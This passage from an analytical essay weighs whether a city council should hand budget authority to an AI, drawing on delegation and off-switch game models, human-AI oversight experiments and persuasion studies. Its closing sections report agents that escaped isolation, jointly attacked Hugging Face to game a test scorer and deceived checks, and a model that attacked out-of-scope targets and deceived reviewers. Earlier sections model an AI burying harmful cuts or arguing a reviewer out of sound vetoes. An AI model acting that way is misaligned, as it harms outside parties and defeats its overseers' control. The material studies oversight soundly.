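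E should be the chance that the council understands a bad budget, which may differ from its chance of understanding an average one. An AI that wanted to slip a cut past the council would bury it deep in the budget, making E lower. But auditors may look hardest at whatever seems odd, which would make E higher. Experiments on how often people catch a machine's errors give the best idea of E.

### How delegation changes what people know

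So far E and e have been fixed, but in the full model they depend on how hard each side chooses to investigate. With the original payoffs, becoming informed is worth B·(1−a·e), or 0.145 in the example, to a council that can overrule the AI. After delegation it is worth only B·(1−e), or 0.1, because the council's knowledge is useful only when the AI has failed to find anything. If a bad budget means a loss of 10, becoming informed is worth 0.595 before delegation and still 0.1 after it. Delegation therefore lowers E, because councillors have much less reason to read a budget they can no longer stop.

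Delegation raises e, the subordinate's effort, because a subordinate works harder when nobody can overrule him. Aghion and Tirole count this among the main benefits of delegation, and they mention companies such as General Motors that decentralised to get more initiative from their divisions. The benefit may not carry over to AI. How thoroughly a system analyses a budget probably depends more on its training and on the computing time the city pays for than on whether the council can overrule it. The council would still lose interest, however, so delegating to an AI may bring much less of the benefit while keeping most of the drawback.

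The model also gives some reason to delegate decisions that matter little to the superior or on which she can trust the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment and bargaining with unions at headquarters while leaving purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. A city that followed the same practice would delegate administration and keep decisions about its overall direction.

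### An adviser who wants a little more

A council that keeps the decision may get worse advice as a result. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate with sufficiently different aims tells his superior less if she can overrule him. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard analysis of this problem, showed that a biased expert reports only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

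Suppose the right amount for a council to spend on a housing programme could be anything from nothing to $100 million, with every amount equally likely. An AI knows the right amount and the council doesn't. The AI always wants to spend $10 million more than the council would, and nobody can check what the AI reports.

If the council believed exact figures, the AI would add $10 million to each. The council would learn to subtract $10 million, the AI would then add $20 million, and exact figures would soon tell the council nothing. The AI can still give a credible rough report by saying only whether the right amount is below or above $30 million. The council then spends the middle of the reported range, $15 million or $65 million. When the right amount is exactly $30 million, the AI prefers $40 million, which is halfway between the two, so either report suits it equally. For any smaller amount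 it prefers $15 million, and for any larger amount $65 million, so it gains nothing by lying.

Measure spending on a scale from 0 to 1, call the AI's bias b (here 0.1), and let the council's loss be the square of its error. If it delegates, the AI always overspends by b and the loss is b². If it asks for advice and the AI can usefully distinguish N ranges, the average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

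*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) derives this formula and the limits on N, the number of ranges the AI can distinguish. It can distinguish two ranges only if the bias b is below 0.25, three only if b is below about 0.083, and four only if b is below about 0.042. With a bias of 0.1, the AI can distinguish two ranges, and the loss is 0.031 under advice and 0.010 under delegation. With a bias of 0.3, the AI can't say anything believable, so the council spends $50 million whatever it hears. The loss is then 0.083 under advice and 0.090 under delegation.

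| AI's bias | Best advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With two or more ranges, the formula's second term alone is at least b², so delegation beats advice whenever the advice contains any information at all. Delegation remains better until the bias reaches about 0.29, where letting the AI decide is as bad as guessing. *Informational control and organizational design* summarises Dessein's general result from 2002 that delegating to a perfectly informed expert is better than asking for advice when their preferences are not too far apart. Unless the conflict is extreme, a council in this setting usually does worse by letting the expert propose and keeping only a veto than by delegating outright, because the expert shapes each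 proposal to get past the veto.

This model supports the last step more strongly than the previous one. The council gains by delegating as long as the AI's goals roughly match the council's, whereas in the previous model it lost a little.

But Dessein's result depends on features of human experts that an AI may lack. A council can decide which data its AI system sees, while it can't limit what its finance director knows. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that the result reverses when the principal can restrict how precise the expert's information is, even without learning the information itself. The council can also check some of the AI's reports, such as its revenue forecasts, and the system has less reason to exaggerate if it expects to be caught.

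Whether the council is choosing an amount or picking between fixed options also matters. When any amount is possible, a council that learns the AI's exact recommendation always wants to trim it a little. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) contrasts this with a setting in which the principal can follow the expert's recommendation as given, so advice and delegation can produce the same decision. If the council must choose between two sites for a fire station, a small difference in aims may never be enough to make it reject the AI's choice. The council can then keep the decision without losing information. The remaining risk is that the AI stops investigating and the council stops listening, and neither can escape this pattern alone.

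### Letting the AI decide within limits

Full delegation is rarely the best way to delegate. The economist Bengt Holmström started the study of how much discretion to give an agent. Economists have since applied it to monopoly regulation and trade agreements, according to *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019). For the housing programme, the best rule lets the AI spend any amount up to a cap of $100 million minus the AI's bias.

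With a bias of $30 million, the cap is $70 million, and the AI reaches it whenever the right amount is $40 million or more. Amounts between $40 million and $100 million average $70 million, so the cap is what the council would choose if it knew only that the AI had reached it. Below the cap, the AI overspends by $30 million but responds to every change in need. The average loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.054, which is lower than under either advice (0.083) or full delegation (0.090). The advantage over guessing disappears only when the bias reaches $50 million (b = 0.5).

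The cap works because the council commits to it beforehand and doesn't reopen the decision after seeing the AI's request. If the council used each request to work out the right amount and then cut the budget to match, the AI would go back to making vague requests.

Jain and Roy apply the same reasoning to a treasury and a spending agency. Agencies tend to want larger budgets than the treasury does, and the gap widens when the economic outlook is good, so a public economic forecast changes how far the treasury should trust the agency's account of its needs. When the treasury relies on advice it cannot verify, the most valuable forecast is one that removes the conflict, because the agency can then be candid. A treasury that limits the agency with a budget cap instead gains most from a forecast that reveals a large conflict, because it then knows when to take discretion away. A city that let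 an AI allocate its budget could likewise tighten the cap in years when it had reason to expect the AI's aims to differ more from its own.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow or veto it. Its objective is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain what that is, while the human knows. The robot gains exactly as much from waiting as the human gains from having a veto, because they share the same objective.

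Suppose a robot proposes an action with a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. A human who can tell which case holds will block the action only when it is harmful, which raises the expected value to 9, so the veto is worth 5. In general, if the robot would otherwise act, a perfectly rational human's veto is worth the expected harm it prevents. If the robot would otherwise do nothing, the veto is worth the expected benefit of the good proposals the human lets through. Its value is never negative in either case, so a robot with the right aims has no reason to disable the off switch that makes the veto possible.

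Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human blocks a share q of the bad proposals and wrongly blocks a share f of the good ones. With the same odds, her veto is worth

5q − 9f

If she catches 60 per cent of the bad proposals and refuses 20 per cent of the good ones, the veto is still worth 1.2. If she refuses 40 per cent of the good ones, it is worth −0.6 and everyone would be better off without it. A council that catches only one bad budget in ten must refuse fewer than about 6 per cent of the good ones for its veto to be worth having. So a veto can be worth having even when its holders catch few errors, provided they rarely refuse anything good.

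Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently. Their human is more likely to approve a proposal the better it is, and makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. The robot's belief about the proposal's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They show that the value of asking her is

σ² × (how steeply her approval rises with quality) − |μ| × (how often she overrules the robot's best guess)

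A human veto is more valuable when the AI is unsure what to do and when the human has good judgment. It is less valuable when the AI is confident, because each mistaken correction then loses more. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do and the passenger has very poor judgment, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Defenders of moving from advice to authority think government is heading the same way. They argue that as an AI system builds up a good record and officials fall behind, the AI's uncertainty (σ) shrinks and the officials' approval becomes a weaker sign of quality.

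A robot that is sure of itself but has misjudged what people want will treat a correct refusal as an error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then do little of value, and the loss grows with the number of options, which is very large in a city budget. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the human reasons imperfectly, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the machine to leave its off switch alone.

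These proofs about the robot's behaviour also assume that it shares the human's aims. The expression 5q − 9f gives the value of a veto without that assumption. It applies to any system whose proposals have those odds, whether the bad ones come from errors or from bad aims, as long as the system can't bypass the veto.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an AI has code that will delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. Code for 1.0 is worth 3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Code for 2.0 is worth 5 on 2.0 but −5 on 1.0, where it crashes the computer.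 All four combinations are equally likely.

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average can rise to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the one case where her knowledge could prevent a crash. The user is better off when the AI sometimes acts without asking, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her interests.

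Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other does, that side can decide alone at no loss. The condition for dropping human approval is therefore that the AI has the right aims and knows everything relevant that the officials know. An AI may come close to this in revenue forecasting, but councillors probably still know more about what residents want. Partial fixes can go wrong, because giving the human more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less often when both play their best strategies.

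Asking is free in all these games, and Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the original game depend on this. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the analysis to many steps, with an AI that chooses between acting and asking and a human who chooses between trusting and overseeing. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) deducts one amount from the pair's payoff when the AI asks and another when the human oversees. If the AI asks and the human trusts it, the pair lose the first amount and gain nothing. If she oversees, they gain the value of her correction minus both amounts. With deductions of 0.5 for asking and 1 for a proper review, the perfect veto from the earlier example is worth 3.5 instead of 5. A council that approves every budget without reading it has a veto worth −0.5, and it could do better by either reading the budgets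 or giving up the vote.

### Waiting when the step can't be undone

A handover of authority affects many later decisions and may be permanent. Arrow and Fisher made the relevant argument in 1974, about building projects that permanently destroy natural land. If a choice is irreversible and people may learn more later, keeping the choice open has its own value, which economists call option value and which a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

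Using the numbers from the off-switch example, suppose that handing authority to a good system is worth 10 in total, handing it to a bad one is worth −50, and the chance that the system is bad is 10 per cent. An irrevocable handover today is then worth 9 − 5 = 4. If the council instead waits a year for a test that always reveals which kind of system it has, it loses 1 by waiting but hands over only to a good system. Waiting is therefore worth 9 − 1 = 8, so even a council that was indifferent to risk would wait.

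The test needn't be perfect. If it catches a share q of bad systems and passes every good one, waiting is worth 3 + 5q, which exceeds 4 when q is above 0.2. A test that catches more than one bad system in five justifies the delay. False alarms raise the bar: if the test also rejects 10 per cent of good systems, it must catch more than 38 per cent of the bad ones. With no false alarms, waiting pays when

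catch rate × chance of a bad system × harm it would do > cost of waiting

This rule doesn't always favour waiting. If the chance of a bad system is below 2 per cent, even a perfect test isn't worth a cost of 1. The test also isn't worth it if waiting costs more than 5, as an AI company in a close race might believe it does.

An ordinary government would probably lose much less by waiting, because it keeps the AI's advice in the meantime. It gives up only the extra benefit of letting the system act without approval, which is small if officials follow nearly all the advice anyway. If that benefit is 0.1, a test has to catch only 2 per cent of bad systems to be worth waiting for.

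If a council can take authority back, handing it over at once may be better than waiting. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which an agent acts without prior approval but the superior can stop him afterwards, as a legislature can impeach a president. Stopping him causes her some loss, so she intervenes only when his action would cause a larger one. Suppose the council hands over at once, always recognises a bad system in time, and can revoke its authority. If the damage done by then and the loss from revocation total less than 10, handing over is better than accepting a loss of 1 to wait. This favours moving from advice to authority for decisions that a city can easily reverse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents that take irreversible actions, so the total could be well above 10 even where the law allows revocation.

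### Odds that nobody knows

All these calculations assume that the council knows the bias or the odds. Jain and Roy let the conflict between treasury and agency vary with the economy, but both sides still know its expected size. A council may have no such knowledge of its AI's aims.

The ratio E ÷ (1 − E) doesn't depend on a, which measures how closely the AI's aims match the council's. A council that knows how often it catches bad budgets can therefore work out how much delegation would multiply its risk without knowing a, but it can't work out how large the risk was to begin with.

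Uncertainty about the AI's bias does more to weaken the case for delegating to a biased expert. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. If it were certain to be 0.25, the average, delegating would beat ignoring the AI and spending $50 million every time. But the loss rises with the square of the bias, so delegating loses 0.125 on average, against 0.083 for ignoring the AI. A cap on the AI's spending limits the damage. Suppose the council puts the bias at $30 million and sets a cap of $70 million, but the true bias is $70 million. The AI then spends $70 million whatever the need, and the loss is 0.123, compared with 0.49 without a cap.

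The same is true of an irrevocable handover. If the chance of a bad system is 20 per cent instead of the 10 per cent the council assumed, handing over today is worth −2 and waiting for a perfect test is worth 7. If the chance is really 1 per cent, handing over today is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 8.9. A needless wait therefore loses the council much less (0.5) than a mistaken handover (9), but only if the test can tell a good system from a bad one. If the test catches nothing, waiting loses the council 1 and leaves it facing the same gamble a year later.

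## Experiments on people who approve or reject AI advice

Two quantities in the models have to come from experiments: the share of bad proposals that a human reviewer stops, and the share of good ones that she wrongly refuses. There is a case for the last step only if reviewers stop few bad proposals or wrongly refuse many good ones. Researchers have run hundreds of relevant experiments. Typically, a participant looks at a case, sees what an AI recommends and makes the final choice, which corresponds to the "recommendation" rung of the ladder.

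### Whether a person improves on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. Comparing the team with the person alone shows whether the AI helps. It is harder for the team to beat whichever did better alone, and when that is the AI, this second comparison shows what the person adds.

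The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and error rates, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of −0.5 means the team scored half a standard deviation lower.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
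| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In decision tasks, people chose among fixed options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. In more than 95 per cent of the teams, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The loss of 0.54 therefore fairly directly supports the premise that human approval sometimes replaces a good decision with a worse one.

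Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. They give the example of an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone again 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

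These figures give a rough idea of how many errors people caught. The AI got 27 cases in 100 wrong in both tasks. To get 90 in 100 right with the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors, or 63 per cent. With the hotel reviews they made the results worse overall. If they corrected ten errors, they must have changed fourteen right answers to wrong ones. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the value of the human check depended on how well people knew the subject.

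Most of the AI systems in that analysis did not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the teams again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it probably covers few experiments on the newest models.

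If AI systems keep improving, they will outperform people at more and more tasks, and this evidence suggests that giving people the final say will then lower accuracy more often. But an accuracy score counts every mistake equally, while a veto over public decisions may be there to stop a few very harmful ones. The reviewer in the off-switch example stops 60 per cent of the bad proposals and rejects 20 per cent of the good ones. The AI alone would be right 90 per cent of the time, and her veto would lower that to 78 per cent. The veto still adds 1.2 to the expected value of each decision, because the mistakes she prevents are so much worse than the ones she makes, but an experimenter who scored only accuracy would conclude that she should step aside.

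### Risk scores and the weighing of values

Many public decisions can't be graded for accuracy. A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial must estimate the chance that the defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date, then weigh that chance against the defendant's liberty. Governments give judges computer-generated risk scores to improve the estimate, and supporters assume that the scores don't change how judges weigh risk against liberty.

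Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested that assumption on 2,140 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants made simulated decisions about pretrial release and about government loans for home improvements. To separate how people estimated risk from how much weight they gave it, Green and Chen examined how likely participants were to detain a defendant or refuse a loan at a given level of perceived risk.

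The scores made people's predictions more accurate, but also changed how they weighed risk in their decisions. In the pretrial cases, participants reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave 8.3 per cent less aid.

This complicates the idea that a council can take its facts from an honest adviser and supply the values itself. If the city's system shows the chance of overspending beside every option but not how many people would lose a library, councillors may grow warier of overspending without deciding to. The experiment therefore supports the claim that advice already determines part of what happens, but the part it measured was fairly small. If an adviser's choice of emphasis determined 8 per cent of a council's spending on loans, the council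 would still decide most of the policy.

Green and Chen did not test officials, but they describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one. That experiment could not show whether the score had changed the judges' estimates of risk or how much weight they gave to risk, so Green and Chen designed theirs to distinguish the two.

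People who review AI advice do not always show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is the usual explanation for weak oversight. In two experiments on a public-sector task, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no automation bias in either experiment. In the second, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

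Because of this pattern, which researchers call selective adherence, an average catch rate can mislead. A reviewer may stop most of a system's errors but let through those that match her own prejudices, so her veto would least protect the people a biased system treats worst.

Professional experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. In the research that Green and Chen review, experts overrode some wrong predictions in practice, but wrong predictions also made expert judgments worse. People who departed from an algorithm's advice usually did so at the wrong times.

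### When the adviser can argue

In most experiments so far, the AI gave its answer and the person accepted or rejected it. A council can also question a modern AI system, and the system can argue back. This matters because a veto is useful only if the person holding it doesn't let the adviser talk her out of using it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about a neutral topic instead. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted fourteen minutes.

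The human persuaders in that experiment included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than that. Across the experiments, 48 per cent of the participants who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

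The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted how much participants' views shifted, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

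The effect of persuasion on a veto depends on which refusals the AI can reverse. Suppose the reviewer from the off-switch example must discuss every refusal with the AI first. If it talks her out of half of her sound refusals and half of her mistaken ones, her veto is worth 0.6 instead of 1.2. If it reverses half of the mistaken refusals and none of the sound ones, the veto is worth 2.1, because she refuses fewer good proposals. If it reverses half of the sound refusals and none of the mistaken ones, the veto is worth −0.3. Since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, the first case seems the most realistic for a system that argues for whatever it has proposed. An AI whose goals conflicted with the council's could choose its arguments to bring about the third.

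Councillors would probably be harder to persuade than these participants. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited survey volunteers who had no decision to make and instructed the AI to persuade them. Nobody in the conversation argued the other side, whereas a councillor would also hear from staff, colleagues and opponents. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

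The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A council could therefore leave time between the system's presentation and the vote, but a budget can rarely wait for months, and a system that the council consults every week can repeat its arguments.

### Attempts to improve oversight

The most effective measure against persuasion was limiting the AI to the length and speed of a human debater. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this, the AI sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it as persuasive as elite debaters whom the researchers had coached for eight hours. A council could do something similar by setting a page limit for budget proposals and a minimum time between revisions. Its AI adviser would still be as persuasive as a well-prepared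 champion debater, but staff might have time to check its claims.

Researchers have studied explanations more, but with weaker results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected team performance. In 2026, they found that teams gained more over the human working alone when the AI gave explanations. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because a team can also improve if an explanation persuades the person to defer more often to a stronger AI. The comparison was also exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

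Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first or by making them wait. Designers call these methods cognitive forcing functions. *To trust or to think* (2021), as cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), found that they can reduce overreliance on AI. But a good veto also has to let good proposals through. A reviewer who has committed herself to an answer may stick to it even when the AI is right, and she would then reject more good proposals as well as more bad ones.

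An experiment can measure whether advice removes errors or introduces them if it records what people think before they see the advice. In the City Manager Game from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants play city managers who make a forecast from the information on a card, may then receive advice from an AI or a human expert, and submit a final forecast. Researchers can then compare each participant's two forecasts with the true answer.

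A second AI could criticize the first, as in Shulman's proposal for rival advisers. It could check 37 claims in the time a councillor takes to read one. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant only one persuader at a time, so their results don't show how much a critic would weaken the AI's advantage. If people are swayed by the number of claims they hear, a critic might help by answering each one, or people might side with whichever AI wrote more.

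Results have been better when people and AI do separate parts of a task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis tested this, too few to be conclusive, but in 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better when compared with either the human alone or the better of the human and the AI. These comparisons were exploratory too. For a city, dividing the work this way would mean leaving the revenue forecast to the system and the choice between libraries and clinics to the council, so that neither spends time correcting what the other does best. This supports keeping a human decision, but a narrower one than approving a finished budget.

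Whatever method an organisation chooses, it has to find out whether its own reviewers can use it. Johann Laux, who leads a research project on oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, described on the institute's podcast how a manager might instead give the overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then tick a box to record that the overseer has had instruction. The manager would have to test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instruction worked, which Laux admits is slow and expensive. He also pointed out that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human catches nothing, the extra trust is misplaced, and people might have been safer knowing that nobody was checking.

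### Short tasks with known answers

About 85 per cent of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of options. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only experiments that scored performance, which requires some agreement on what counts as doing well. There is no such agreed standard for choosing between a library and a clinic. Green and Chen's study is a rare one of decisions that nobody could mark right or wrong, so it measured how far a risk score shifted those decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues used real policy questions, but they measured only whether people changed their minds, not whether the changes were wise.

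The participants also differed from government officials. Many were online workers or students who handled a series of small cases and lost little if they were wrong. In the 2026 analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. An official who spends months on one budget has more time and more reason to be careful, although she may also lose skill as the system takes over her work. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues observe in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that governments have widely adopted these scores, but researchers still know little about how front-line staff use them.

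Catch rates from these experiments may also be too high for the case that worries critics most, in which an AI hides something harmful, such as a cut buried deep in a budget. An image classifier that mistakes one bird for another isn't hiding the mistake.

Even a reliable finding that officials are weak overseers would not settle the dispute, because both sides could use it. A defender of the last step can say that the council should stop voting on the system's budgets, since its vote stops few errors and introduces others. A critic can say that the council should stop relying on the system, since nobody can tell when it is wrong. Choosing between these conclusions requires knowing how good the system's decisions are without the council. The experimenters knew this for the hotel reviews because they had the right answers, but a city has no right answers to check against when it chooses between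 libraries and clinics.

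## Tests and incidents in which AI systems made the decisions

Researchers can find out how an AI system would decide without a council only by letting it decide. They have mostly done this in games, where a bad choice hurts nobody. In 2026, however, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools) took unauthorised actions on real computer networks.

### Nuclear crises in simulation

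In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes both experiments and points out that such experiments usually involve a single decision or simplified payoffs, so a model cannot build or lose a reputation.

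His own simulation ran longer. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. It had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, each described in words without a number showing how extreme it was. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the model affected.

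| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini chose it deliberately once. Eight of the 30 actions conceded something to the opponent, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions, even when it was losing.

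GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. In one timed game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear strike on the last turn. Its opponents had described its past conduct accurately and concluded that it would keep holding back. Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

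A council that has watched its system through five years without a crisis could make the same mistake as GPT-5.2's opponents. Its record of the system's behavior would be accurate but little help in predicting what the system would do if the city were about to default.

The rates of nuclear use deserve less weight. Each model's percentages come from only 14 appearances, so a single game changes them by seven points. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and he accepts that he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. The tournament had no human players for comparison, and people might also have been reckless in a game that somebody had to win. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The lack of concessions is harder to dismiss, because it was consistent across every model and scenario. It also matters in ordinary politics, where a government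 that can never back down is dangerous too.

### Proposals that people preferred

AI systems have done much better at designing options for people to choose from. In 2022 Koster and colleagues had people play an investment game in which some started with more money than others. Players paid into a shared fund, which grew and was then divided among them. The researchers trained an AI system to design a rule for dividing the fund that would win players' votes, and a majority preferred its rule to the alternatives. The rule partly made up for unequal starting wealth and gave less to players who had contributed only a small share of their money.

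In a study by Tessler and colleagues (2024), members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on real political questions. An AI system drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more often than not.

Both results are good evidence for using AI to find policies that people can agree on. They are weaker evidence for giving AI the authority to decide, because people in these experiments still judged what the AI produced, and it succeeded only if they approved. A city could copy the method by asking its system for a budget that most residents would vote for and then holding the vote.

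Authority also exposes an AI to people who want something from it. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, where it ordered stock and set prices. Employees talked it into discounts, and the shop lost money. Later models may run a shop much better, but a system that controlled a city's budget would face more determined people, including contractors with AI systems of their own.

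### Agents that went beyond their tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research.

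Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks and unethical, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Of the 533 agents already active when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. One agent that stayed out had reasoned that the activity was malicious.

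The agents also organised themselves. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. Much of this effort went into deception meant to get past a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal OpenAI model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. He adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to deceiving the scorer.

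The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't run the main model themselves. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other such cases across the major AI companies.

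During a routine evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agents took what AISI calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had told the agents which systems they could attack but not how they could use the open internet, and OpenAI reports that AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. The software developer Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising, pointing out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' safeguards.

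AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, entirely inside a simulation and again with its safeguards off. Astra completed an attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks included deceiving the simulated people meant to review its work. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked others.

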